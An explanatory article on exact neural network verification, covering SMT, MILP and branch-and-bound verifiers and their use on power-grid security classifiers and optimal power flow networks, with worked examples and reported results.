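# Exact verification of neural networks in power grids, cars, robots, medicine and computer networks

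## What an exact verifier proves, and how

Neural network verification checks whether a trained neural network meets a stated condition for every input in a region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. Ordinary testing, by contrast, runs the network on a finite sample of inputs and counts the errors. An exact (or complete) verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that the condition holds across the region or returns an input that violates it.

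The field's first substantial test problem was aircraft collision avoidance. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 prototype neural networks meant to advise unmanned aircraft when to turn. Researchers have since applied exact verifiers to neural networks that assess the security of power grids, steer cars and robots, predict blood glucose and manage traffic on computer networks.

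### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The weights and constants stay fixed after training, so a verifier can treat the network as one long formula.

Most exact verification concerns networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). A node is active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and becomes zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so once you know which nodes are active, it reduces to a single linear formula that is easy to reason about. Verification is hard because there are so many possible combinations of active and inactive nodes.

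A property is a statement of the form "for every input in this region, the output meets this condition". In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), the task is to decide whether g(x) ≤ τ for every x in a box X, where g(x) is the network's single output, X sets a range for each input, and τ is a threshold. Any x in the box with g(x) > τ is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so the user has to trust the solver or get a certificate from it.

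Researchers most often check local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of those of x. A network can be locally robust at x and still label x incorrectly, and the property doesn't cover inputs further away.

The same check can be written as an optimisation problem. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) take a network that gives "safe" a score y₁ and "unsafe" a score y₂, and minimise y₁ − y₂ over all inputs within a distance ε of a reference point that the network classifies as safe. If the minimum is above zero, the network classifies every input in that region as safe. Engineers can also use this form to find the worst-case violation, the largest amount by which a network's output can break a limit anywhere in the region,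 which is often more useful to them than a yes or no.

### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two ReLU nodes is enough to show the main idea. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose the claim is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 2.

The approach that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges through the network one node at a time. Since x is at most 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at most 2 − 0, so f(x) ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it combines the first node's value at x = 2 with a value of 0 at the second node, which occurs only when x ≤ 1.

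A better approach keeps track of x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how to enclose a ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the two ends of the graph, and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example this gives

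f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − α(x − 1).

With α = 2/3, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 4/3, the best that any slope gives. So the straight-line method improves on interval arithmetic but still fails to prove the claim.

We can prove the claim by splitting the region at x = 1. Where x ≤ 1, the second node's input is at most zero, so the node is inactive and f(x) = ReLU(x), which is at most 1. Where x ≥ 1, both nodes are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The two pieces cover the whole interval, so the claim holds. The proof needs the algebra as well as the split, because interval arithmetic alone does not account for the two x's cancelling and would still give an upper bound of 2 where x ≥ 1.

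### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval arithmetic and the straight-line bound are sound but incomplete. Whatever they prove is true, but they leave some true properties undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain the difference between incomplete and complete methods using the set of outputs that a network can produce from the input region. An incomplete method uses a larger, simpler set that contains the true one. If the larger set satisfies the property, so does the true set, but if it doesn't, the true set still might. A complete method uses the exact set, so it can always reach an answer given enough time.

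A complete verifier may take a long time to reach an answer, so users set time limits. A run that hits its limit with neither a proof nor a counterexample is a timeout, which is not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that each test instance in the field's yearly competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and that a timeout earns no points. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the queries. Unlike an incomplete verifier, however, it can answer more of them if the limit is extended.

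### Three families of verifier

Complete verifiers come from three traditions, which by now borrow heavily from one another.

The first uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas over arithmetic can be satisfied. The user supplies the network's equations, the input region and the negation of the property. Any assignment of values that satisfies them all contains a counterexample, and if there is none, the property is proved. Katz and colleagues built their Reluplex solver by extending the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear constraints. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. They found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed all the others.

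Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and the best-known tool of this family. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool recomputes the bounds on every node each time it reaches a new case, then searches for values that reduce the total violation of the ReLU constraints. It can also pass the entire problem to a commercial optimiser. For some kinds of run, it produces a proof certificate, which is a tree of cases in which each final case includes a short calculation showing that it contains no counterexample. A separate program then checks the tree.

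The second family uses mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP: optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues' tool MIPVerify belongs here. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and an earlier calculation has shown that x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the node is active and 0 when it is inactive, and replaces y = max(x, 0) by

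y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a),  y ≤ u·a,  a ∈ {0, 1}.

When a = 1, y ≤ x − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. The constraint y ≤ u·a then only repeats the known upper bound. When a = 0, y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The constraint y ≤ x − l(1 − a) then only repeats the known lower bound. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. If the bounds show that x is never negative or never positive, the node is stable and needs no binary variable.

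The example from before has two ReLUs and so four settings of the binary variables, a₁ for ReLU(x) and a₂ for ReLU(x − 1):

| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs that fit | f(x) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – | – |

The maximum is 1, which matches the hand proof. A real solver avoids listing every setting. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. It then uses the solution to discard whole groups of settings.

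The number of cases the solver can discard depends on the bounds l and u. With tight bounds, the relaxed version of the example gives a maximum of 4/3, the same as the straight-line method. With loose bounds of −10 and 10 on both nodes, it gives 5.5 and leaves the solver with far more work. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed the bounds for the small region around each image, the solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per image. When they computed them for all possible images, it took 56.47 seconds, and the average number of cases it explored rose from about 2 to about 650. Computing the tight bounds took another 3.44 seconds per image, but the total was still only about 3.5 seconds.

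The third family is branch and bound with fast bound propagation. Branch and bound means splitting a problem into cases, bounding the output in each, and splitting further wherever the bound is inconclusive. MILP solvers do this internally, and the newer verifiers do it with bounds that are designed for neural networks and quick to compute. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual form as a search tree in which each branch fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive, and bound propagation runs again at every node. The alternative is to split the input region, as the hand proof did.

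The leading tool is α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2025 competition. Li and colleagues describe its usual pipeline, which starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If that fails, the tool makes a single pass with straight-line bounds, an incomplete check that may already prove the property. If it doesn't, the tool starts to branch, processing tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. If the time budget runs out first, the result is "unknown". Its simplest splitting rule cuts the widest input range in half, which in the example is at x = 0.5. This cut also works, because on the left f(x) = ReLU(x) is at most 0.5. On the right the first node is active, and since ReLU(x − 1) is never less than x − 1, f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

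The families of verification tools overlap, and a tool's family is a poor guide to its speed. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) counts both α,β-CROWN and Marabou as branch-and-bound tools, and α,β-CROWN falls back on a mixed-integer formulation for some smaller networks. In an early comparison, Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which solved three and ran out of time on the rest after four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight. Later the same year, Tjeng and colleagues reported a MILP verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The tasks differed, but much of the change came from better encoding and bounds.

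### Why the cost can explode

Each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided has two possible states, so each one doubles the number of combinations. Ten undecided ReLUs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In the worst case, a verifier that works by splitting has to check a large share of these combinations, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. The total number of nodes in the network matters much less. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most of those were stable over the small regions they checked.

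The size of the region matters for the same reason. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around a particular input to one of their 300-ReLU networks in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for δ = 0.1.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the explosion in general. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. 3-SAT asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause is true if at least one of its three alternatives is. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for each true alternative and 0 for each false one, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is not. The sum of these outputs is the number of clauses satisfied. A verifier that was always fast could therefore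 solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, fast. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

Soltanalian proved that adding random noise to every weight does not make verification easy in the worst case, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few theorists believe. The hard cases therefore probably do not depend on weights lining up exactly. But his theorem concerns networks that an adversary picks to be difficult, and he says it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

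None of this proves that verification must take exponential time. Theorists used to come closer to proving this by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, but OpenAI proved that hypothesis false in October 2026. The consequences for verification look small so far. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Verification is still NP-hard, and the splitting methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

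Exact verification is easier for networks with few inputs, which are common in control. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, point out that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n nodes per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 nodes, that is about 2,500 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵, possible on-off combinations. Most of these combinations cannot occur for any input, like the one in the last row of the table above. Marabou uses this when it spreads a query over several processors. By default, it divides the input ranges if there are ten inputs or fewer, and splits on ReLUs otherwise.

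Worst-case theory is a poor guide to running times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites measurements showing that better algorithms and hardware have made MILP solvers three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, although the problems they solve are still NP-hard. One mostly has to try a given network to find out whether it can be verified exactly in practice.

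### What a proof covers, and what to ask of each use

An exact proof applies to the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run the network. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic in their solver for speed, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against error increased confidence but did not guarantee correctness. Marabou's certificates address part of this problem, but they work with only some of Marabou's features.

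The larger gap is that a proof about a neural network controller alone does not establish where the car or robot will end up. That depends on the closed loop, which is the controller and the system it acts on, considered together over time. Li and colleagues show how to put a model of the system into the same formula as the network, so that the verifier bounds both at once. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the model describes the real system.

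Three questions therefore apply to every documented use. Which property did the verifier check, and would anyone responsible for the system care about it? How long did the check take, on what size of network, and how many runs timed out? Averaging only the finished runs can make a tool look much better than it is. Did the result change a decision, such as whether to retrain the network, choose a different one, or keep it out of service? A counterexample that nobody acts on is still a worthwhile research finding, but it is weaker evidence that verification is useful in practice.

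How much weight an answer carries depends on how close the network was to service. At the first of four stages, researchers trained the network for a study, often on public or simulated data. At the second, a company supplied it, which ties the work to a real product or at least to a real engineering team. At the third, the network has run on hardware, such as a physical robot or a test vehicle. At the fourth, it is in operation and people depend on it. The order is rough, since a student's network may run on a robot while a company's never leaves the laboratory.

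## Classifying power-grid operating points as safe or unsafe

An operating point is the state of a power grid at one moment, mainly how much each generator produces and each area consumes. Operators need to know whether the grid would keep working at that point if a line failed, and a neural network trained on simulated examples can estimate this almost instantly. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis were, to their knowledge, the first to verify neural networks for power systems. They trained classifiers for three public model grids and used a MILP solver to find out how the classifiers behave at operating points between the simulated examples.

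### What makes an operating point safe

The main criterion is N-1 security. A grid with N components is N-1 secure if it stays within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, share a flow of 120 MW equally. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW, so the operating point is not N-1 secure. The overloaded line may then disconnect too, and in this way a single failure can grow into a blackout. US reliability rules require N-1 security (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*). Planning for several failures at once is much harder, because a grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single outages but 499,500 possible pairs.

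For one of the three grids, the researchers also required small-signal stability, meaning that the grid settles after a small disturbance. Engineers test this by approximating the grid's equations with linear ones around the operating point and computing the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a motion that grows or shrinks like e^(λt), so the grid settles if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the standard test in *Data-Driven Decision Making for Enhancing Small-Signal Stability in Hybrid AC/DC Grids* (2025). To add a margin, *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) requires a damping ratio, −Re(λ)/|λ|, of at least 3%, at which an oscillation loses about a sixth of its size each cycle.

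Checking an operating point conventionally takes a separate calculation for each possible outage. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) of the Electric Power Research Institute writes that the full calculation is too slow to repeat after every action an operator might consider. Operators therefore rely on fast linear estimates, which can miss overloads. In Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's study, the neural network was roughly 3,000 times faster than the conventional assessment, taking 0.00007 seconds per operating point instead of about 0.22 seconds.

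### Two checks on a classifier

In the simpler check, local robustness, the solver searches within a fixed distance ε of an operating point for the input that scores highest for the opposite class. Every input is scaled from 0 to 1, so ε = 1% lets each generator, load or wind farm vary by up to 1% of its range.

The other check finds the largest box around a point with one guaranteed class. It treats ε as an unknown and solves

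minimise ε, subject to |xᵢ − xᵢ,ref| ≤ ε for every input i, and the network putting x in the opposite class.

The largest-box check finds the distance from the reference point to the nearest input with the opposite class, so all closer inputs have the same class as the reference point. Both checks use the MILP encoding of the network. The largest-box check tends to be more useful to an engineer, who would otherwise have to guess a suitable ε. It can also verify the class across large parts of the input space if the reference point is extreme, such as the grid with everything at its minimum.

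### The nine-bus grid

The smallest grid has nine buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The classifier's four inputs are one load and the outputs of two generators and a wind farm. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis simulated 10,000 operating points and labelled each for N-1 security using DC power flow, a linear approximation to the physics of the grid. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons on 8,500 points and tested it on the other 1,500.

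The network classified 98.3% of the test points correctly. Of its 26 errors, 15 were false alarms and 11 were the dangerous kind, unsafe points classified as safe.

The researchers then pruned the network, forcing 80% of its weights to zero and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell to 97.8% and the dangerous errors rose from 11 to 15, but the mean time for a largest-box check on a laptop fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. With fewer terms in each node's weighted sum, the solver can usually bound the sum more tightly, so fewer ReLUs need a binary variable.

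They also ran three checks that extend across much of the input space and compared each result with the true limit of the simulated grid. The percentages below are shares of each input's range.

| Question | True value | Full network | Pruned network | Time, full | Time, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest "unsafe" box around maximum generation and load | 53.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 1.5 s | 0.3 s |
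| Largest "safe" box around minimum generation and load | 31.7% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 473 s | 2.1 s |
| Highest wind output at which some operating point is "safe" | 92.5% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 6.5 s | 0.4 s |

The networks come within about four percentage points of the truth in every row, and most of the differences are on the cautious side. The exception is the pruned network's safe box. The solver proved that the network classifies every point in a 32.7% box as safe, but the true safe box reaches only 31.7%, so the network must misclassify the unsafe points between the two. The 31.7% comes from heavy sampling, which can miss unsafe points, so the true safe box may be even smaller, but not larger.

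A box that spans 32.7% of each of four input ranges also fills only about 1% (0.327⁴) of the input space. The researchers can certify more boxes around other points, but each one requires a separate solver run.

An exact verifier will search impossible inputs unless the user rules them out, so the answers in the table depend on an extra constraint that generation and consumption must balance. One generator, the slack generator, makes up any difference, but only within its limits. Without this constraint, the solver found that the pruned network would accept wind output of up to 99.1%. It had set the other generators and the load to zero, so the slack generator would have had to absorb all the wind power, which is beyond its limits. With the constraint, the answer fell to 89.0%.

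### When a change of class is an error

A power grid has a real boundary between safe and unsafe operating points, and a small increase in one generator's output can cross it. A change in the network's classification at that boundary is correct, whereas in image recognition a tiny change to a picture should almost never change its label.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis told the two cases apart by using the grid model to compute the true class of each class-changing input that the solver found. If the true class had also changed, the input had crossed the security boundary. If it had not, they counted the input as an adversarial example, meaning that a small change had made the network misclassify it.

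This method can miss errors. Suppose a grid becomes unsafe when the flow on a line exceeds 100 MW, but the network has learned a boundary of 101 MW. The network correctly classifies a flow of 102 MW as unsafe. If the flow may vary by 1.5 MW, the solver goes down to 100.5 MW, which the network classifies as safe although the grid model shows an overload, so the test counts an error. If the flow may vary by 3 MW, the solver goes down to 99 MW, where the score for "safe" is even higher. The network and the grid model both classify that point as safe, so the test counts no error, even though the network still misclassifies flows between 100 and 101 MW. The counts of adversarial examples are therefore lower bounds.

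On the nine-bus grid, the pruned network misclassified 2.2% of the test points with no change to the input. The solver found adversarial examples for another 1.3% at ε = 1% and for 2.9% at ε = 10%.

The researchers then ran the same search on the training data, found 1,152 adversarial examples, added them with their correct labels and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test points with an adversarial example fell from 1.3% to 0.7% at ε = 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% at ε = 10%. For changes above 1%, the share of points whose class could change at all stayed about the same, as you would expect if most of those changes cross the real boundary.

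Verification changed what the researchers trained and led to a better classifier, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from using exact verification. Simulating another thousand points near the boundary might also have helped, and a search for counterexamples that took less computation might have found many of the same inputs.

### Larger grids and fuller physics

The classifier for the 162-bus grid has 17 inputs (12 generators and five wind farms) and four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Its safety criterion covers the outage of 24 critical lines. The pruned network made 17 errors on 3,000 test points, 11 of them dangerous.

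Here the researchers asked how far the grid must move from zero generation before the network classifies any point as safe. For the unpruned network, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes. For the pruned network, it took 560 seconds without the power-balance constraint and 22 seconds with it. Adding the constraint also raised the answer from 59.4% to just over 65%, against a true value of 66.2%. This is reasonably close, as the researchers say, but the remaining error is dangerous because no point closer than 66.2% is safe, so the network wrongly classifies an unsafe point at just over 65% as safe.

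At ε = 1%, more than 99% of the test points kept their class under every allowed change. At ε = 10%, the solver found adversarial examples for 129 of the 3,000. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest that retraining could reduce this number, but they report retraining only for the nine-bus grid.

The 14-bus grid is small but has the most realistic definition of safety. The researchers used the full AC equations instead of the linear approximation, and required both N-1 security and small-signal stability after each outage. They simulated 10,000 evenly spaced points across four generator settings, and only 1.36% of them were safe. The classifier scored 99.8% on the test set, where always answering "unsafe" would have scored 99%. It classified none of the 1,485 unsafe test points as safe and recognised 12 of the 15 safe ones. Fifteen safe points are too few to tell how well the network has learned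 the boundary.

### Proving that the class is right

In all of these proofs, the solver's formula leaves out the grid's limits, so a guaranteed class can still be wrong. The researchers have to check the result against the grid model afterwards, one point or one box at a time.

Christianson and colleagues included the grid's limits in the proof. Under the linear DC model, each line limit after each outage is an inequality aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, where x lists the net power entering the grid at each bus. The safe region is the set of all x satisfying every inequality. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe points stays inside it. The team chose an input-convex neural network, whose weights between hidden layers can't be negative. This makes its output f(x) a convex function, so the region it classifies as safe, f(x) ≤ 0, is also convex.

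To check the inequality aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, the solver maximises aⱼ·x over all points the network classifies as safe. If the maximum is at most bⱼ for every j, the network never classifies an unsafe point as safe. Each maximisation is a convex problem, so the solver doesn't need to branch and avoids the large number of cases that branching usually creates.

If a check fails, they shrink the network's safe region until it fits. Suppose the network accepts values from −3 to 3 but the true limits are −2 and 2. Replacing f(x) with f(1.5x) shrinks the accepted range to −2 to 2. With many inputs, even slight shrinking removes most of the accepted region. In their experiment, which had 26 dimensions, shrinking by a factor of 1.1 would cut the region's volume about twelvefold. They therefore include the shrinking step in training, rather than applying it only afterward, so that the network learns a shape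 that needs little shrinking.

They tested this on a 39-bus grid against the loss of up to two lines, leaving out cases that split the grid or almost always caused an overload. Their networks classified no unsafe points as safe, as the theory guarantees, and ran 10 to 20 times faster than checking every outage. Ordinary networks classified 1% to 3% of the unsafe points as safe. However, the new networks raised false alarms on 2% to 5% of safe points, compared with 0.5% to 1% for ordinary networks. That seems a good trade-off for a screening tool, since a false alarm leads to some extra caution while a missed overload could start a blackout. The method also depends on the true safe region being convex, which the full AC equations do not ensure.

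To prove stability, researchers can train a network as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must decrease as the system moves towards rest. If a verifier proves that the function always decreases inside a suitably shaped region, the system returns to rest after any disturbance that starts there. The proof covers the equations that model the grid as well as the network. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) verified such a network, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a system of two generators. α,β-CROWN completed the proof, while a tool based on an SMT solver had not finished after seven days.

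In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) build stability functions from small neural networks that can be reused across grids with different layouts. They verified these functions rigorously only for small systems and used sampling for medium-sized ones, because rigorous verification would have taken too much computation.

### From MILP to larger networks

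MILP gives exact answers but scales poorly. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) also notes this problem for networks that compute dispatch. Bound propagation has since allowed exact checks on a much larger grid. In *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, Su and Zhao (2024) used α,β-CROWN on a neural network for a 500-bus synthetic model of the South Carolina grid. The neural network predicts transient stability, or whether the generators stay synchronized after a large fault. Its inputs cover 60 generating units and 206 loads.

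Su and Zhao took 1,000 random operating points and let every input vary by up to 5%. A quick search found counterexamples for 63.4% of the points. Linear bounds proved that the class could not change for 29.7%, and branching, the complete part of the method, proved it for another 6.5% that the faster steps could not settle. The other 0.4% remained undecided, and the average check took 0.196 seconds. They do not report the true class of the counterexamples, so the 63.4% does not separate the network's errors from real crossings of the stability boundary.

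Su and Zhao also used the verifier to revise a generation plan. An optimiser first chose the cheapest generator settings that a network predicted would be stable, at a cost of $19,035.60. The verifier found that forecast errors could change the predicted class, and two of the hundreds of simulations with random errors were unstable. Su and Zhao then raised the required safety margin and repeated the process until the settings passed verification. The final plan moved 25.53 MW from one generator to another, cost $22.20 more, and was stable in every simulation they ran. This is the clearest case here of a proof changing how a grid would run, although the grid was simulated and the evidence that the plan is stable comes from sampling.

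More recent work has extended verification to graph neural networks, which pass information along the grid's lines. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) checks such networks on grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses while both the power at each bus and the electrical properties of the lines vary. The method is sound but incomplete, because it never splits an undecided ReLU into cases.

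### How close these networks are to service

All of these networks are at the first stage of use, and none of the studies reports using a verified classifier in a control room. A 2022 article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine on certified regions and retraining said that neural networks would be used for security assessment once operators had performance certificates and were satisfied with the results.

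Four years later, Manoharan still writes that no operator will hand control to a learned policy without evidence that its actions respect N-1 security, but proposes to supply that evidence by screening outages statistically instead of verifying a neural network. For each operating point, the method scores every outage with a quick linear estimate and runs the full power-flow calculation on a random sample. It then skips the outages that score below a cutoff, which is set so that, at a given confidence level, no more than a chosen share of the skipped outages would overload a line. On grids of up to 1,354 buses, this saved 29% to 75% of the full calculations.

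This guarantee is weaker than a proof because it allows some of the skipped outages to be dangerous, and Manoharan says it can't replace full checks where the rules require them. But it is based on new calculations for the current grid, and it holds even when the linear estimate is badly wrong. On the largest grid under stress, that estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused one. A proof about a classifier trained on last year's operating points would not reveal that kind of failure.

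## Checking networks that set generator outputs

Some neural networks predict how much power each generator should produce, so a wrong output can overload equipment directly. For these networks, researchers usually compute the worst-case constraint violation. For security classifiers, which judge an existing plan, they check whether the predicted class stays the same.

### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand at every bus and keep the grid within its limits. Operators solve it to run the grid, clear electricity markets and plan new equipment.

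The DC form uses the same linear approximation as DC power flow, treating voltage magnitudes as constant and the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The AC form uses the full physics, including voltage magnitudes and reactive power, which oscillates between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Because power depends on products of voltages in this form, the problem is neither linear nor convex, and solvers are slower and may miss the cheapest plan.

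As wind and solar make supply less predictable, operators need to solve OPF for many scenarios in near real time. A neural network can approximate each solution in a single pass, but ordinary training does not guarantee that its outputs stay within the limits.

Suppose generator A costs $20 per MWh and can produce up to 100 MW, generator B costs $50 per MWh, and demand d varies from 60 to 140 MW. The cheapest plan uses A up to its limit, so B should produce ReLU(d − 100). A network has instead learned ReLU(0.9(d − 100)) for B's output, and A, as the slack generator, supplies the rest. At d = 140, B produces 36 MW and A has to produce 104 MW, which is 4 MW over its limit. This is the worst-case violation over the range of demands. If all demands are equally likely, the average violation is 1 MW.

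At d = 140, the network's plan costs $3,880 an hour, while the true optimum costs $4,000. The plan is cheaper only because it overloads A, so its cost means little unless you also know how large the overload is.

### Exact worst cases for the DC problem

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed worst cases for networks that solve the DC problem. They used seven model grids of 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently from 60% to 100% of its maximum. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 80% of the weights forced to zero. A MILP solver then searched the whole input region for the largest value of three quantities:

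- the constraint violation, in megawatts, of any generator or line limit;
- the distance between a predicted generator output and the optimal one, as a share of that generator's range;
- the lost optimality, or how much more the predicted plan costs than the optimal one.

Calculating the constraint violation requires only the network's formula and the grid's linear equations. Calculating the other two also requires the true optimum for every possible demand, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. The researchers replaced the inner problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a DC plan satisfies exactly when it is optimal. Some of these are either-or conditions, each of which adds another binary variable to the MILP. In the example above, either A is at its 100 MW limit or raising that limit would save nothing.

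On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation at each test point averaged 8.2 MW. The worst in the 100,000 training and test samples was 149.4 MW, but the solver found one of 997.8 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The worst line-limit violation was 15.6 MW in the samples, while the solver found one of 510.8 MW. Sampling came much closer on the nine-bus grid, where the worst generator violation it found was 2.5 MW and the true worst case was 2.8 MW. That grid has only three loads, compared with 99 on the 118-bus grid, so 100,000 samples cover its possibilities well. On the 57-bus grid, the solver reported that no input in the region would overload a line.

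The worst distance on the 118-bus grid was 265.7% of a generator's range, compared with 35% in the samples. The loss of optimality was much smaller, at 1.6%. The networks' plans cost about the right amount, but some are physically impossible.

To compute the worst violations on a laptop, tightening the bounds on the ReLUs took an average of 3.4 minutes per network and solving the two MILPs took 1.4 minutes. Computing distance and lost optimality together took 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid, but the solver had not finished after three hours on the 162- and 300-bus grids.

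These figures may not be exact, because Venzke and colleagues assumed that any ReLU that was always active or always inactive across the samples would stay that way for every input. This removed more than half of the binary variables, but it also excluded any input outside the samples that would switch one of those ReLUs. The violations the solver found are real, but a larger one could exist unless a separate proof shows that the fixed ReLUs never switch.

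The worst inputs lay at the edges of the region, as in the two-generator example. The researchers therefore suggest training a network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use. When they narrowed the checked range to 68–92% of maximum load, all the worst cases on three of the grids fell below 20% of their original size. This is hard to do at the top of the range, where the grid is under most strain. They had left out loads above 100% because the DC problem often has no solution there, which would leave few correct answers to train on.

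### Many limits in one query

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are often much faster than a general MILP solver, but they expect a single network with a simple condition on its output. A power grid has hundreds or thousands of limits. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, found a way to combine them using the identity

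min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

If two generators have margins x and y before reaching their limits, the smaller margin is x − ReLU(x − y). For margins of 5 MW and −3 MW, this gives 5 − 8 = −3 MW. Further layers compare the smaller margins from each pair in the same way until only the smallest of all is left. If that number is never negative, no generator ever exceeds its limit. The result is exact, and comparing 68 generators takes only 67 extra ReLUs.

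The test used a 300-bus grid and a network with 1,000 ReLUs, and let each load vary by 25% either way. The generator limits were scaled from 80% to 120% of their normal values. At 80% to 110%, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about 6 seconds, while Gurobi took 35 to 43 seconds. At 120%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The reported speed-up of more than 100 times therefore comes only from the 120% run, and the speed-up in the other runs was about seven times. α,β-CROWN also had the advantage of a powerful graphics processor. For the grid itself, it matters more that the network failed at the normal limits and passed only when they were 20% higher.

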